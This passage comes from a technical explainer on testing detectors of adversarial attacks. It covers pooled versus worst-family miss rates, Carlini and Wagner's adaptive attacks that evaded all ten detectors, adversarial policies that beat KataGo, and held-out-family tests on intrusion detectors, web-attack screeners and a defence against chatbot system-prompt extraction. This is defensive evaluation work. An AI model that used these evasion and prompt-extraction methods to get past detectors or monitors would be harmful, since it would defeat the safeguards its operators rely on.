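The bound also applies only to the trained detector that the testers used. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their verifier three times from different random starting points. On CIFAR-10, its detection rate averaged 39%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points between runs. Sampling error with 1,000 attacks should be only about 1.5 points. Retraining the same design on the same data therefore seems to change the score more than the choice of test attacks does. A manufacturer that retrains its detector for a software update can't assume the old score still applies.

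### Pooled, average and worst-family rates

In the stop-sign example, suppose the manufacturer reruns the library test with new attacks, again 300 from each family. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented. The detector misses 72 of the 1,500 attacks, compared with 75 in the first run. It misses three each from pixel changes, stickers, projected light and electromagnetic injection, and 60 from acoustic disturbance.

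The pooled miss rate is 4.8% (72 out of 1,500). The average of the five family rates is also 4.8%, because the families are the same size. The miss rate for the worst family is 20%. The manufacturer required the detector to flag at least 90% of the attacks in the library. The detector passes if the requirement applies to all the attacks together, but fails if it applies to each family.

The three figures correspond to different attackers. If an attacker chooses family *f* with probability *w* and the detector misses a share *m* of that family, the chance that an attack gets through is the sum of *w* × *m* over the families. The pooled rate sets *w* to each family's share of the library, as if attackers chose their methods in the same proportions as the test team. The average uses the same *w* for every family. An attacker who knows the family results would use only acoustic attacks and get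 through 20% of the time.

Testers can also change some of these figures without changing the detector. The table shows the effect of adding 1,200 sticker attacks, with the same 1% miss rate, or of merging acoustic and electromagnetic attacks into one family called "sensor interference".

| Reported figure | Original test | 1,200 more stickers | Two families merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled miss rate | 4.8% | 3.1% | 4.8% |
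| Average of families | 4.8% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| Worst family | 20% | 20% | 10.5% |

Adding easy tests improves the pooled rate, and merging families improves the other two. The worst-family rate is the hardest to improve by accident, but it is meaningful only if the team finalizes the families before seeing the results.

People who test fingerprint and face recognition have dealt with this problem for years. *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (ISO/IEC 30107-3, 2023), a standard for testing whether biometric systems can detect fakes such as artificial fingerprints, requires evaluators to rate each type of fake separately. To show why pooled rates mislead, ISO/IEC compares two systems tested on ten types of fake, with 100 attempts for each type. The first system detects every attempt with nine types and none with the tenth, for a pooled rate of 90%. The second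 detects 85% of attempts with every type. ISO/IEC considers the first system less secure because an attacker who learns about the tenth type can get in every time. If something else prevents attackers from using that type, the first system is better.

That exception could matter for the stop sign. If the manufacturer fits a camera mounting that blocks the relevant vibrations, the 20% miss rate for acoustic attacks may no longer be a problem. The manufacturer would then need evidence that the mounting works, which the detector's score does not provide.

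ISO/IEC warns that evaluators can't assume that error rates measured on one set of fakes apply to another. Fingerprint fakes vary in material, thickness, moisture, temperature and age, so evaluators could easily define tens of thousands of types from existing materials. A proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of attempts. A larger library doesn't solve the problem, because even those results wouldn't apply to the next new material.

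ISO/IEC cautions that even for types in the test, a non-zero error rate proves only that a fake can succeed, and a more skilled tester might succeed more often. Other laboratories won't necessarily reproduce the rates, and slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. As with the 30 recordings, the uncertainty for each type depends on the sample size, here the number of fakes and people tested. Biometric fakes are physical objects presented to a sensor, so they are more comparable to stickers and projected light than to pixel changes, but the statistical argument isn't specific to fingerprints.

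### When the attacker knows about the detector

A fixed library normally contains attacks designed to fool the classifier but not the detector. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know about the detector, the second knows everything about it, and the third knows how its developers trained it but doesn't have the trained detector.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers believed, even against attackers who ignored the detector. The detector designed by Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of attacks made with two simple methods. Against a stronger method that also ignored the detector, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false alarm rate of 28%. At 30 frames a second, that is about 30,000 false alarms an hour. All these attacks are small pixel changes, so testers whose library lists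 "pixel changes" could get either result, depending on which method they used.

Another detector relied on a quirk of its test images. It worked well on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose border pixels are nearly always black, because the attacks made those pixels slightly brighter. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between attacked and clean images. A manufacturer could make the same mistake if, for example, all its clean recordings came from one camera and all its attacked ones from another.

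Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they tested when they had full knowledge of each one. Two of the detectors had caught about 98% of attacks on digit images when the attacker didn't know a detector was there. Attacks designed to evade those two succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only about 10% larger. Limiting what the attacker knew didn't help much either. Carlini and Wagner built attacks against their own copy of one detector, trained on different data, and 98% of them worked on the original.

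The quality of an adaptive test depends on who runs it. Carlini and Wagner tested a detector that adds randomness to the classifier and looks for unstable answers. The detector caught their first adaptive attack 60% of the time. They worked out why the attack had failed, reformulated it, and succeeded 98% of the time. A team that stopped after the first attack might have reported the 60% as evidence of robustness.

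Part of this testing became routine for image classifiers with RobustBench, a public ranking launched in 2020. It runs each submitted model against the same set of strong attacks with the same limit on pixel changes, so a developer can no longer get a good result by choosing weak attacks. This makes classifiers easier to compare, but the set is still a fixed library, and a defence that hinders those attacks may still fail against one designed to defeat it.

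Reviewers can also check whether a claim about a detector is plausible before they run any attack. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector robust at one distance can be turned into a classifier robust at half that distance. Distance here means any measure of how far apart two images are, such as the largest change to any pixel value.

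Take a clean image *x* that the system labels correctly, and suppose that it either rejects or correctly labels every image within distance *ε* of *x*. An attacker changes *x* by at most *ε*/2. The new classifier runs the original system on the attacked image, and there are two possibilities:

1. The system gives a label. The attacked image is within *ε* of *x*, so the label is correct.
2. The system rejects the image. The classifier then searches everything within *ε*/2 of the attacked image for an image that the system accepts, and copies its label. There is always at least one, since *x* itself is in range. And any image it finds is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* from *x*, so the copied label is correct.

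The search would take far too long with a real neural network to be a practical way to build a classifier, but Tramèr uses it as a sanity check. If a detector really had 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value can change by up to 8 on a scale of 255, then a classifier could achieve 90% when pixel values change by up to 4. The best classifiers at the time reached about 79%. Tramèr applied the same check to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claimed results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. None of their developers had claimed such a breakthrough, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors completely.

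This doesn't prove that the 12 claims were false. The implied classifier has unlimited computing time, which perhaps makes great robustness less surprising. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computing into robustness, and that the main limit seems to be training data. The construction needs no more of that than the detector did. This seems a good reason to suspect the claims, though it depends on what researchers currently know how to do and isn't part of the proof. The check is also hard to apply to acoustic attacks or stickers, because it is less obvious how to measure distance for them.

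Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) follow much of the advice from this history in their evaluation. They attack each detector directly, check that every attack stays within its limit, and report how often the attacks succeed. They compare their verifier with four simpler detectors, which use signals such as the classifier's confidence. When attacked directly, these four missed between 97% and 100% of successful attacks. On CIFAR-10, one had an AUC below 1%, which means it almost always rated attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones.

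The verifier did better, but 51% to 58% of attacks still got past it, depending on the images and the method. Nearly all its advantage came from training on attacks aimed at the verifier. In a CIFAR-10 run, 99.8% of attacks got through without that training, compared with 54% with it. These results easily pass Tramèr's check, because they imply a classifier with a robust accuracy of roughly 40% at best, well below the 79% that researchers had already reached.

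Those attacks limited the change to each pixel. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tried an attack the verifier hadn't been trained on, which limits the total change to the image instead. It got past the verifier 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10, a third set of photographs. Both kinds of attack would probably count as "pixel changes" in the manufacturer's library, so even a worst-family score can hide a setting in which the detector misses almost every attack of one kind.

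### Adaptive attacks on a decision model

Decision models have the same problem, and the best evidence comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack in which a weak opponent, trained to beat KataGo, exploits a mistake in how KataGo evaluates ring-shaped groups of stones. One member of the research team learned to do this "cyclic" attack by hand and beat several superhuman programs.

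Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They measured how each defended program performed against existing attacks, then trained new opponents against it. These opponents could query the program without limit but couldn't see its internal parameters.

KataGo's developer had already introduced the first defence, which was to start a small share of training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained the program against the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker against it. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was causing the mistake.

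The number of "visits" measures how extensively a Go program examines possible continuations before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defence | Wins for existing attacks | Wins for newly trained attacks | Type of new attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on attack positions | 0% | 92% | Cyclic |
| Training on attack positions | 0% | 91% at 512 visits | "Gift" |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 81% at 512 visits; another attacker won 42% at 65,536 visits | Cyclic |
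| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | Cyclic |

The first defence would have scored perfectly on a fixed library containing only the old attack. But a slightly modified version of that attack won 92% of its games against the defence, and training it took only 8% of the computing used for the defence.

Most of the new attacks belonged to the old family. They differed in the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, and a human player would find them all about equally easy to counter. But KataGo's training on one version didn't carry over reliably to the others. People had grouped the attacks by how similar they looked, and the network evidently didn't generalise by that similarity. A classifier trained on some stickers could likewise fail on others that look the same to a test engineer.

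The gift attack was a new family of attack, in which the opponent tricks KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where the rules then prevent KataGo from recapturing. Tseng and colleagues found it by starting from an early version of the old attacker that hadn't yet learned the cyclic strategy. It works less well than the cyclic attacks when KataGo searches more deeply, but testing with ring-shaped groups would not have revealed it.

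The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the opponent that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, even after about 1,400 days of computing on a single graphics processor. An attack success rate therefore means little without knowing how much computing the attacker used and what the defender's settings were. It is also unclear how many attackers could practise this much against a car's decision model, which they would first have to copy or simulate. But Go should be an easy case for the defender, since the program is much stronger than any human and the rules allow only a limited set of moves each turn, whereas a road junction offers an attacker many more options.

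Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program. The obstacle was finding the attacks, which in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and a recent cyclic attack to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic opponent, which built a larger ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

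## Detection of attack families left out of training

A held-out-family test simulates attacks that nobody has invented yet. Testers remove one whole family of known attacks from the data, build the detector with the rest, and count how many of the removed attacks it catches. Some detectors that catch more than 99.9% of known attacks miss most attacks from a held-out family, while other studies report almost no misses.

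### How to run the test

Suppose the manufacturer in the stop-sign example wants to hold out acoustic attacks. The test has six steps:

1. Fix the list of families before looking at any results.
2. Remove every acoustic attack from the data used to train the detector, choose between versions of it and set its threshold.
3. Train the detector again from scratch on clean recordings and the other four families.
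4. Set the threshold on clean recordings, at the same false alarm rate as before.
5. Run the detector on the acoustic attacks and on new clean recordings, and report both rates.
6. Repeat with several random starting points, then do the same for each of the other families.

With five families and five starting points, this takes 25 training runs.

An attack family can still influence a detector after it has been removed from the training data. If engineers train 20 versions of the detector without acoustic attacks and keep the one that does best on them, they have used those attacks to choose the detector.

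Thresholds need the same care when they are set using known attacks. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, tested systems in which a fast model screens every request to a website and passes the suspicious ones to a slower, more thorough examiner. One of their rules uses known attacks to set a threshold that should let through at most 5% of attacks, but this limit holds only for attacks that resemble the ones used to set it. With ModernBERT, a small language model trained to recognise web attacks, the rule let through 1.2% of attacks from known families, but 65% of path traversal attacks, which use sequences such as "../" to reach private files, when that family was held out.

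A detector may score low on a family left out of training because that family is hard to detect even with training. To check this, Kisielewicz and colleagues tested the same traversal attacks on detectors that had trained on traversal and detectors that hadn't. With 5% of benign requests allowed through to the slow examiner, ModernBERT sent it 99.8% of the attacks when it had trained on traversal and 55.4% when it hadn't. For a simpler model that counts short strings of characters, the figures were 97.3% and 2.1%. The manufacturer should make the same comparison for each family.

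The detector's probabilities can also be badly wrong on a held-out family. Assuming attacks and benign requests are equally common, ModernBERT gave 56% of held-out traversal attacks less than a 5% chance of being attacks. If a car's decision component combined such a probability with other evidence, a confident wrong answer would do more harm than an uncertain one.

The manufacturer will ship a detector trained on all five families, but each of these tests uses a detector trained without one of them. A held-out-family test therefore measures how well a method of building detectors works when a family is missing from training. This is still useful, but unlike a library score, the result doesn't describe the performance of the shipped detector.

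### Six families of network attack

Abdulhamid Zaro of Hebron University ran a thorough version of the test on network intrusion detectors in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*. Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, and to hold out a few families only to check that the substitute was realistic. The substitute turned out to be unrealistic, and the mismatch became the subject of the study.

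Zaro used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of five days of network traffic with labelled attacks. Each record, called a flow, summarises one connection in 82 numbers, such as its duration and the sizes of its packets. Removing duplicates left about 1.7 million flows. The attacks fall into six families: denial of service (DoS), which overloads a server; distributed denial of service (DDoS), which does so from many machines; port scans, which look for services to attack; password guessing; botnet traffic; and attacks on web applications.

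Two of the four detectors combine many decision trees. A random forest pools the votes of 100 trees, while XGBoost adds up the outputs of 300, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The other two are neural networks, one convolutional and one a transformer. Zaro set every threshold for a 1% false alarm rate and ran everything with five random seeds, which varied the data splits and the models' starting points. The table gives average detection rates in percent.

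| Attacks tested | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known families | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Known families, altered to evade detection | 99.7 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| DoS, held out | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| DDoS, held out | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Port scans, held out | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Password guessing, held out | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
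| Botnet, held out | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Web attacks, held out | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| **Average of the six held-out families** | **76.2** | **40.2** | **25.8** | **22.8** |

On held-out families, the random forest catches more than three times as many attacks as the transformer, although the first row alone gives no reason to prefer one detector to another.

Every detector caught the held-out DDoS attacks, probably because, as Zaro suggests, their traffic resembles the DoS attacks still in the training data. When DoS was held out instead, the neural networks missed about 96% of DoS attacks despite having trained on DDoS, while both tree detectors caught almost all of them. So a detector may generalise from one family to another but not in the other direction, and an engineer can't predict this from how similar the two families look.

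The averages also hide large differences between seeds. The random forest caught between 81% and 85% of port scans with two seeds and between 23% and 26% with the other three, so its average of 48% is far from the result for any seed. The transformer caught 88% of botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. Kisielewicz and colleagues found similar variation when they trained ModernBERT ten times on the same data. The runs let through between 50% and 81% of held-out traversal attacks, although every run caught at least 98.4% of attacks from known families. The known-family score therefore could not be used to predict which runs would do badly on the held-out attacks.

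### Altered attacks are not new attacks

The second row of the table shows the results when Zaro altered known attacks to evade the detectors. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 numbers, such as the timing and size of the packets sent, but not the server's replies. The changes roughly doubled a typical number at most. The table gives each detector's worst result across several methods of attack.

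Zaro used an exact check to rule out almost completely the possibility that a better attack would have defeated the tree detectors. The output of a set of decision trees changes only when an input crosses one of the trees' cut-off values, so the allowed changes fall into a finite number of cases. An optimisation program can therefore either find a change that evades the detector or prove that none exists. In samples of up to 200 flows per family and seed, the program proved that no allowed change would evade the detector for at least 99.8% of attacks against the random forest and 100.0%, after rounding, against XGBoost.

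XGBoost is therefore very robust within those limits, but it missed about 60% of attacks from held-out families. An altered attack stays close to one the detector was trained on, whereas a new family can produce quite different traffic. Depending on the detector, the detection rate was 24 to 72 percentage points higher for altered attacks than for held-out families. Giving each family equal weight in both averages barely changes this range.

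Both tree detectors scored 99.7% on altered attacks, but the random forest caught nearly twice as many attacks from held-out families as the other. With only four detectors, there is weak evidence that robustness to altered attacks predicts how they rank on held-out families (rank correlation 0.60, *p* = 0.21).

Simple methods meant for unfamiliar inputs didn't close the gap either. Two anomaly detectors trained only on benign traffic caught 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks on average, at the same false alarm rate. A basic form of unknown rejection raised XGBoost's average to 52.7% but lowered the random forest's to 67.0%.

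### How far these results reach

Zaro repeated the experiment on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a separate dataset, with three seeds and without the transformer. The random forest caught 83.3% of attacks from held-out families on average, XGBoost 71.0% and the convolutional network 28.5%. All three still caught at least 96% of altered attacks, so the gap appeared again, though it was smaller for the tree detectors.

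The results for individual families changed much more. XGBoost caught 4.2% of held-out password guessing in the first dataset and 100% in the second. The convolutional network caught every held-out DDoS attack in the first and 40.6% in the second. A family with the same name can evidently be easy to detect in one setting and almost always missed in another, so the manufacturer can't use another team's held-out results for its own camera.

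The random split in the main experiment could have inflated the detectors' scores for known families, because flows from one attack session can appear in both the training and test data. This doesn't affect the scores for a family left out of training. Zaro also trained the detectors on the earliest 70% of each family's traffic and tested them on the rest. Detection of held-out families fell slightly, to 69.6% for the random forest, 37.2% for XGBoost and 18.2% for the convolutional network. With the thresholds unchanged, their false alarm rates rose from 1% to about 1.5% on the later traffic.

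Another weakness is that Zaro altered the summary numbers rather than real packets. Between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke a rule that real traffic must obey, such as that bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration. Enforcing eight of these rules made almost no difference, but an attacker may not be able to send even the traffic that follows them.

Two families were very small, with only 221 botnet flows and 32 web attacks to test per seed, and Zaro draws no conclusions about them. On the four larger families, the random forest averaged 76.0% and XGBoost 53.0%, so the small families pull XGBoost's overall average down considerably, to 40.2%. The neural networks in this study were modest in size, and larger ones might do better.

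### Scores that hide the misses

The same detector can look excellent or useless on a held-out attack family, depending on the metric. Suppose every attack in the family scores higher than 95% of benign inputs but lower than the other 5%. The AUC (the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input) is then 95%. But if the threshold is set for a 1% false alarm rate, the detector catches none of the attacks, because they all score below the threshold.

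XGBoost had an AUC of 94.9% on port scans but detected only 9.7% of them. Averaged over the six held-out families, XGBoost's AUC was 96.6% and the random forest's was 96.3%. Anyone choosing by AUC would have picked XGBoost, even though it caught about half as many attacks as the random forest.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* reports good transfer to new attacks, but gives the results only as AUC. A vision-language model scores how well an image matches a text. Vashagh and Razavi-Far use these models to compare each image with 70 general descriptions, then train a small detector on the pattern of scores. They trained the detector on projected gradient descent, the standard white-box method, and tested it on four other attacks without retraining. Across three sets of photographs and three vision-language models, the AUC ranged from 90.1% to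 99.8%.

Those figures are hard to convert into detection rates. In a separate experiment with attacks of the kind used in training, a reduced version of the detector had an AUC of 94.7% and caught 74% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. The full version had an AUC of 98.7% and caught 93%. An AUC near 90% on a new attack could therefore mean that the detector misses a large share of those attacks at a 5% false alarm rate, and it would miss more at 1%.

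The F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate, can be even more misleading when attacks are rare. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) found that detection of held-out families could fall to zero while F1 stayed above 0.998. They used a weighted F1, which averages the scores for attacks and benign traffic, weighted by the number of flows in each class. If one flow in 1,000 is an attack and a detector never raises an alarm, its weighted F1 is still about 0.9985.

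Detection of a held-out family can also fall sharply at a stricter threshold. The best of the ten ModernBERT runs flagged 81% of held-out traversal attacks when Kisielewicz and colleagues allowed it to flag 5% of benign requests. When they allowed only 0.1%, it flagged 6% of the attacks. The manufacturer should therefore test detection of held-out families at the threshold it plans to use.

### Relatives in the training data

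Some of the good results are probably due to the held-out attacks being similar to the ones in training. In the vision-language study, one of the four new attacks is projected gradient descent with momentum added, and another, AutoAttack, has the same limit on pixel changes as the training attack. A third, Flow, is less closely related because it warps the image instead of editing pixel values. Flow had some of the lowest AUCs, just over 90%. When the detector was trained on Flow itself, its AUC was always above 99%.

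Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested a simple score that is based on the model's confidence in its own label and never trains on attacks. On one set of photographs and one model, this score had a higher AUC than the transferred detector for all four new attacks. On another set with the same model, it did far worse than the transferred detector, with an AUC of 63% against 93% for one of the attacks. The transferred detector therefore seems to have learned something that carries over to new attacks, but its good results on the first set are poor evidence of this because a much simpler method did better.

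The best held-out result comes from a different field, protecting the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot. Attackers try to extract these instructions, often by rewording a question many times. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGuard, a defence against these attacks. When each of four attack families was left out of training in turn, AdvGuard detected 99.98% of the left-out attacks on average, with no false alarms.

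AdvGuard's design helps explain how it can detect attack families left out of training. It builds a branching diagram of the conversation by linking each question to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough. A neural network then classifies the diagram from its shape and the strength of its links, without using the text of the questions. All four attack families are automated methods that can produce many related questions, so their diagrams are likely to be similar. The network can learn the pattern from any three families and recognise it in the fourth.

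There is good reason to expect a detector that looks for related questions to generalise, since attackers may find it hard to avoid asking them. But this reasoning doesn't apply to an attack that needs only one question, or one whose questions have little in common. Nayan and colleagues use a separate component for single questions, and they acknowledge that attackers could spread their questions over several accounts or reword them systematically.

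The held-out test was also probably easier than real use. Each of the four tests used about 2,000 diagrams, half of them benign, so the true false alarm rate could be up to about 0.3% even if a test produced no false alarms. In tests on streams that mixed attacks with ordinary questions, AdvGuard detected between 91.1% and 100% of attacks, with false alarm rates as high as 3.4%.

In tests by Kisielewicz and colleagues, ModernBERT detected some held-out attack families much better than others. When allowed to flag up to 5% of benign requests, it flagged 98% of attacks from two of the large families, cross-site scripting and command execution, but only 56% of path traversal attacks. Perhaps traversal attacks look more like ordinary file paths than like the code fragments in the other families. A test on only the first two families would have missed the detector's weakness on path traversal.

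### Detectors that recognise the test bench

Families can also resemble each other because the same people made them with the same tools. The web attacks that Kisielewicz and colleagues used came with software that sent every attack inside the same kind of request. A classifier given only the outline of each request, without the attack text, separated attacks from benign traffic with an AUC of 100%. Holding out a family from such data would prove very little, because the classifier would recognize the held-out attacks by their outline too. After the team moved the attacks into real requests, the same classifier did no better than guessing.

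A subtler version of the problem appeared in tests on software flaws from 2025 and 2026. After training that included attacks on older flaws, ModernBERT flagged 99% of attacks on the new ones. The researchers then made "benign twins" of 62 attack requests by replacing only the harmful part with an ordinary value, such as a search term. ModernBERT also flagged 89% of these harmless requests, because it had largely learned what requests from a security scanner look like.

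The same could easily happen with the stop sign. If the manufacturer uses one program to add stickers, light patterns and simulated interference to its recordings, all the attacked images may share traces of that program's image compression. The detector could learn those traces from four families and use them to flag the fifth. The manufacturer can check for this by testing harmless counterparts to the attacks: clean images saved by the same program, a plain white sticker on the sign, or a loudspeaker playing a tone that doesn't disturb the camera. Any alarm on these is false, and a high false-alarm rate would mean that the held-out results can't be trusted.

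### Models that may already have met the family

Many detectors start from a model that another company has trained on large amounts of text or images. The manufacturer can remove an attack family from its own data, but it can't remove what that model has already learned about the family. For example, the training data of a general image model might well include photographs of the stickers used in published attacks on stop signs.

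Kisielewicz and colleagues tested Jev and Clef, two commercial models that answer questions such as whether a request is an attack. Both flagged at least 97.6% of the attacks in every held-out family, and they did much better than ModernBERT on traversal attacks. But the team hadn't trained either model on any attacks and had set each model's threshold using only benign requests, so holding out a family changed none of these decisions. The attacks are public and the companies don't fully disclose their training data, so the models may have been trained on the same attacks. The result shows that the models work on families absent from the operator's own data, but not that they would catch a family absent from all their training data.

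One way to test a model on attacks that weren't in its training data is to use attacks published after its release. Jev caught all nine that the team found, and Clef caught four of the five published after its own, later release. With only nine attacks tested, Jev's true detection rate could still be as low as 66%, and all nine belonged to known types. The team also tried to test a model that predated Log4Shell, a serious software flaw disclosed in 2021, on attacks that couldn't have been in its training data. They abandoned the test because the model was so poor at recognising even ordinary web attacks.

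A manufacturer that uses a pretrained image model should therefore record the model's release date and any information about its training data. If an attack family was published before that date, the manufacturer should describe it as "absent from our training data" instead of "unseen".

### What a known family can stand in for

All this evidence comes from digital data (network records, web requests, chatbot questions and edited photographs), so the manufacturer can't use it to predict how well a detector trained on stickers would catch projected light. To find out, it would have to run a test on the real camera. Suppose it does and gets the following results, which are invented, like all its other figures.

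| Held-out family | Detection rate |
| --- | --- |
| Stickers | 85% |
| Projected light | 80% |
| Electromagnetic injection | 50% |
| Pixel changes | 45% |
| Acoustic disturbance | 30% |

The average is 58%, compared with a library score of about 95%. The two best results, for stickers and projected light, may be high because both attacks change the appearance of the sign. When the manufacturer leaves out one, the other is still in the training data, much as DoS was when Zaro held out DDoS. If the rates fall to 35% and 30% when it leaves out both, the results in the table depended on having a similar attack in training. A new attack might not resemble any in the training data, so the manufacturer should report both sets of results, along with the range over several training runs.

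The five families are ones that researchers had already thought of, built and published, and that the manufacturer chose to include, so they are not a random sample of possible attacks. Methods that are hard to discover or need unusual equipment are probably missing, and these may be the ones that leave unfamiliar traces. Adding a sixth published family would give the manufacturer another useful result but would not remove this bias.

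Engineers' knowledge of an attack family can shape the detector even when that family is left out of training. If they added a measure of image blur because they had read that acoustic attacks blur images, the measure stays in the detector after they delete the acoustic recordings from the training data. They are then testing a detector designed partly with the "unseen" family in mind. To avoid this, the manufacturer could freeze the design and test it on families that other people publish later, although enough of them might not appear for years.

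Bad results are more informative than good ones. One badly missed family refutes the claim that the detector catches unseen families in general. Five good results would make the claim more plausible but wouldn't establish it, because the next attacker can search for a method that the detector misses.

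## Telling known attack families apart

When the detector in the stop-sign example raises an alarm, engineers may want a family classifier to identify the attack's family. The best published results range from about 80% to 100% accuracy, depending mostly on how similar the attacks are. A misidentified family affects safety only if the car responds differently to different families, and even a perfect family classifier provides no evidence about unseen families.

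### From an image to a name

A common design for images has three steps:

1. Estimate the change that the attacker made, by reconstructing the clean image and subtracting it from the attacked one.
2. Extract a signature from this difference, meaning the patterns that depend on the attack method more than on the picture.
3. Assign the signature to a family, using a model trained on labelled examples from each one.

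Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, measured how much accuracy depends on knowing the change made to each image. They trained a neural network to sort attacked photographs into 17 classes. The network was right 99.4% of the time when given the exact changes, but accuracy fell to 55% when it was given only the attacked images, with large differences between training runs.

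A defender normally has no clean original to subtract from the attacked image, so Nicholson and Emanuele tried estimating the attacker's changes with JPEG compression. Compression discards fine detail, which tends to include those changes, so subtracting the compressed version from the attacked image leaves a rough copy of them, along with some detail from the picture. With these estimates, the network's accuracy was 85.05% at a moderate compression setting and 84.49% at a much stronger one. Compressed sensing, a more elaborate reconstruction method, reached only 55%.

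The 17 classes separate attacks by strength as well as by type. Four of the five attacks appear at four strengths each, so the network could name the right attack and still get the class wrong. Weak attacks caused most of the errors. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four more weak settings of one attack, accuracy fell to 72% with JPEG estimates of the change but stayed at 97% with the exact change. The 85% therefore probably understates how well the method names the attack itself, and an operator may not need to know its exact strength.

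### Detecting an attack and naming it

Nicholson and Emanuele used only successfully attacked images, so their results don't show whether the network could recognise a clean image. A method can be good at telling attacks apart but poor at detecting them, or the reverse.

*Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Goebel, Bunk and colleagues, 2021) tested both tasks with the same networks. It used clean images and images attacked with two gradient methods aimed at two image classifiers, and compared three ways of preparing an image before it enters the network. The table gives mean average precision, for which a perfect score is 100%.

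| Preparation | Clean or attacked? | Which method and target? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| Filter that brings out fine detail | 95.5% | 83.4% |
| Counts of neighbouring pixel values | 97.0% | 80.8% |

The ranking for naming attacks was the reverse of the ranking for detecting them. Pixel counts went from best to worst, mainly because they made it hard to tell which classifier the attacker had targeted. When the network only had to separate clean images from the two attack methods, the score with pixel counts rose to 97.8%. Accuracy at naming attacks is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the possible names.

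When separate components detect attacks and identify their families, the errors of the two combine. If the detector flags 95% of attacks and the family classifier correctly identifies 80% of those, the system correctly identifies 76% of all attacks.

The family classifier also receives the detector's false alarms. At the 1% false alarm rate discussed earlier, that would be about 1,080 clean frames an hour. A classifier that must choose a known family would label each of these frames, and any attack from an unseen family, as a sticker, a projected light or something else on its list. Unknown rejection is meant to prevent this.

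### Thirteen attacks, three families

*PRAT* (Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) presents the most detailed early benchmark for identifying which attack was used on an image. The benchmark has over 180,000 attacked photographs, made with 13 attacks at various strengths against three image classifiers. The attacks fall into three families: gradient-based, decision-based and universal. Decision-based attacks, which include simple noise and blur, need only the model's answers. Universal attacks use one change to fool a model on many images.

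The system follows the three steps above. One part of its signature extractor detects local patterns, and another detects patterns across the whole image. Together they reconstruct an approximation of the clean image, which the system subtracts from the attacked image to get the signature. A standard image classifier then identifies the attack from the signature and the attacked image together.

The system correctly identified the attack 80.14% of the time and its family 84.72%. The same standard classifier without the signature extractor reached 73.20% and 84.21%. Extracting a signature therefore improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points for individual attacks but only about 0.5 points for families.

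The family result is also less impressive than it looks. Six of the 13 attacks are gradient-based, so always guessing that family would be right 46% of the time. Ambati and colleagues classify three of the noise and blur attacks as decision-based in one place and gradient-based in another. If those three count as gradient-based, the same guess would be right 69% of the time.

Most of the confusion was among NewtonFool, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, three gradient-based attacks that fit a very small change to each image and so leave little for the extractor to find. The Boundary Attack was also hard to identify because it moves randomly along the edge of the region where the model gives a wrong answer, which leaves no regular pattern. Universal attacks and simple noise were much easier to identify.

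Stronger attacks are also easier to identify. For a basic one-step gradient attack, identification accuracy was 74.9% at strength 2 and 94.5% at strength 16. An attacker who wants to avoid identification therefore has a reason to keep the change to the input small.

Ambati and colleagues also trained the system on attacks against one image classifier and tested it on attacks against another. Accuracy fell by 2 to 7 percentage points, from 73–75% to 67–74%. Without the signature extractor, it fell by as much as 20 points. The signature seems to matter most when the attack targets a different classifier from the one in the training data, which is likely if the attacker works from a substitute model.

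In their hardest test, they left some attacks out of training and had the system classify them by family. It was right 57.2% of the time. How much better this is than guessing depends on how many of the left-out attacks came from the largest family. The task was still easier than dealing with an unseen family, because the right answer was always one of the three families in the training data.

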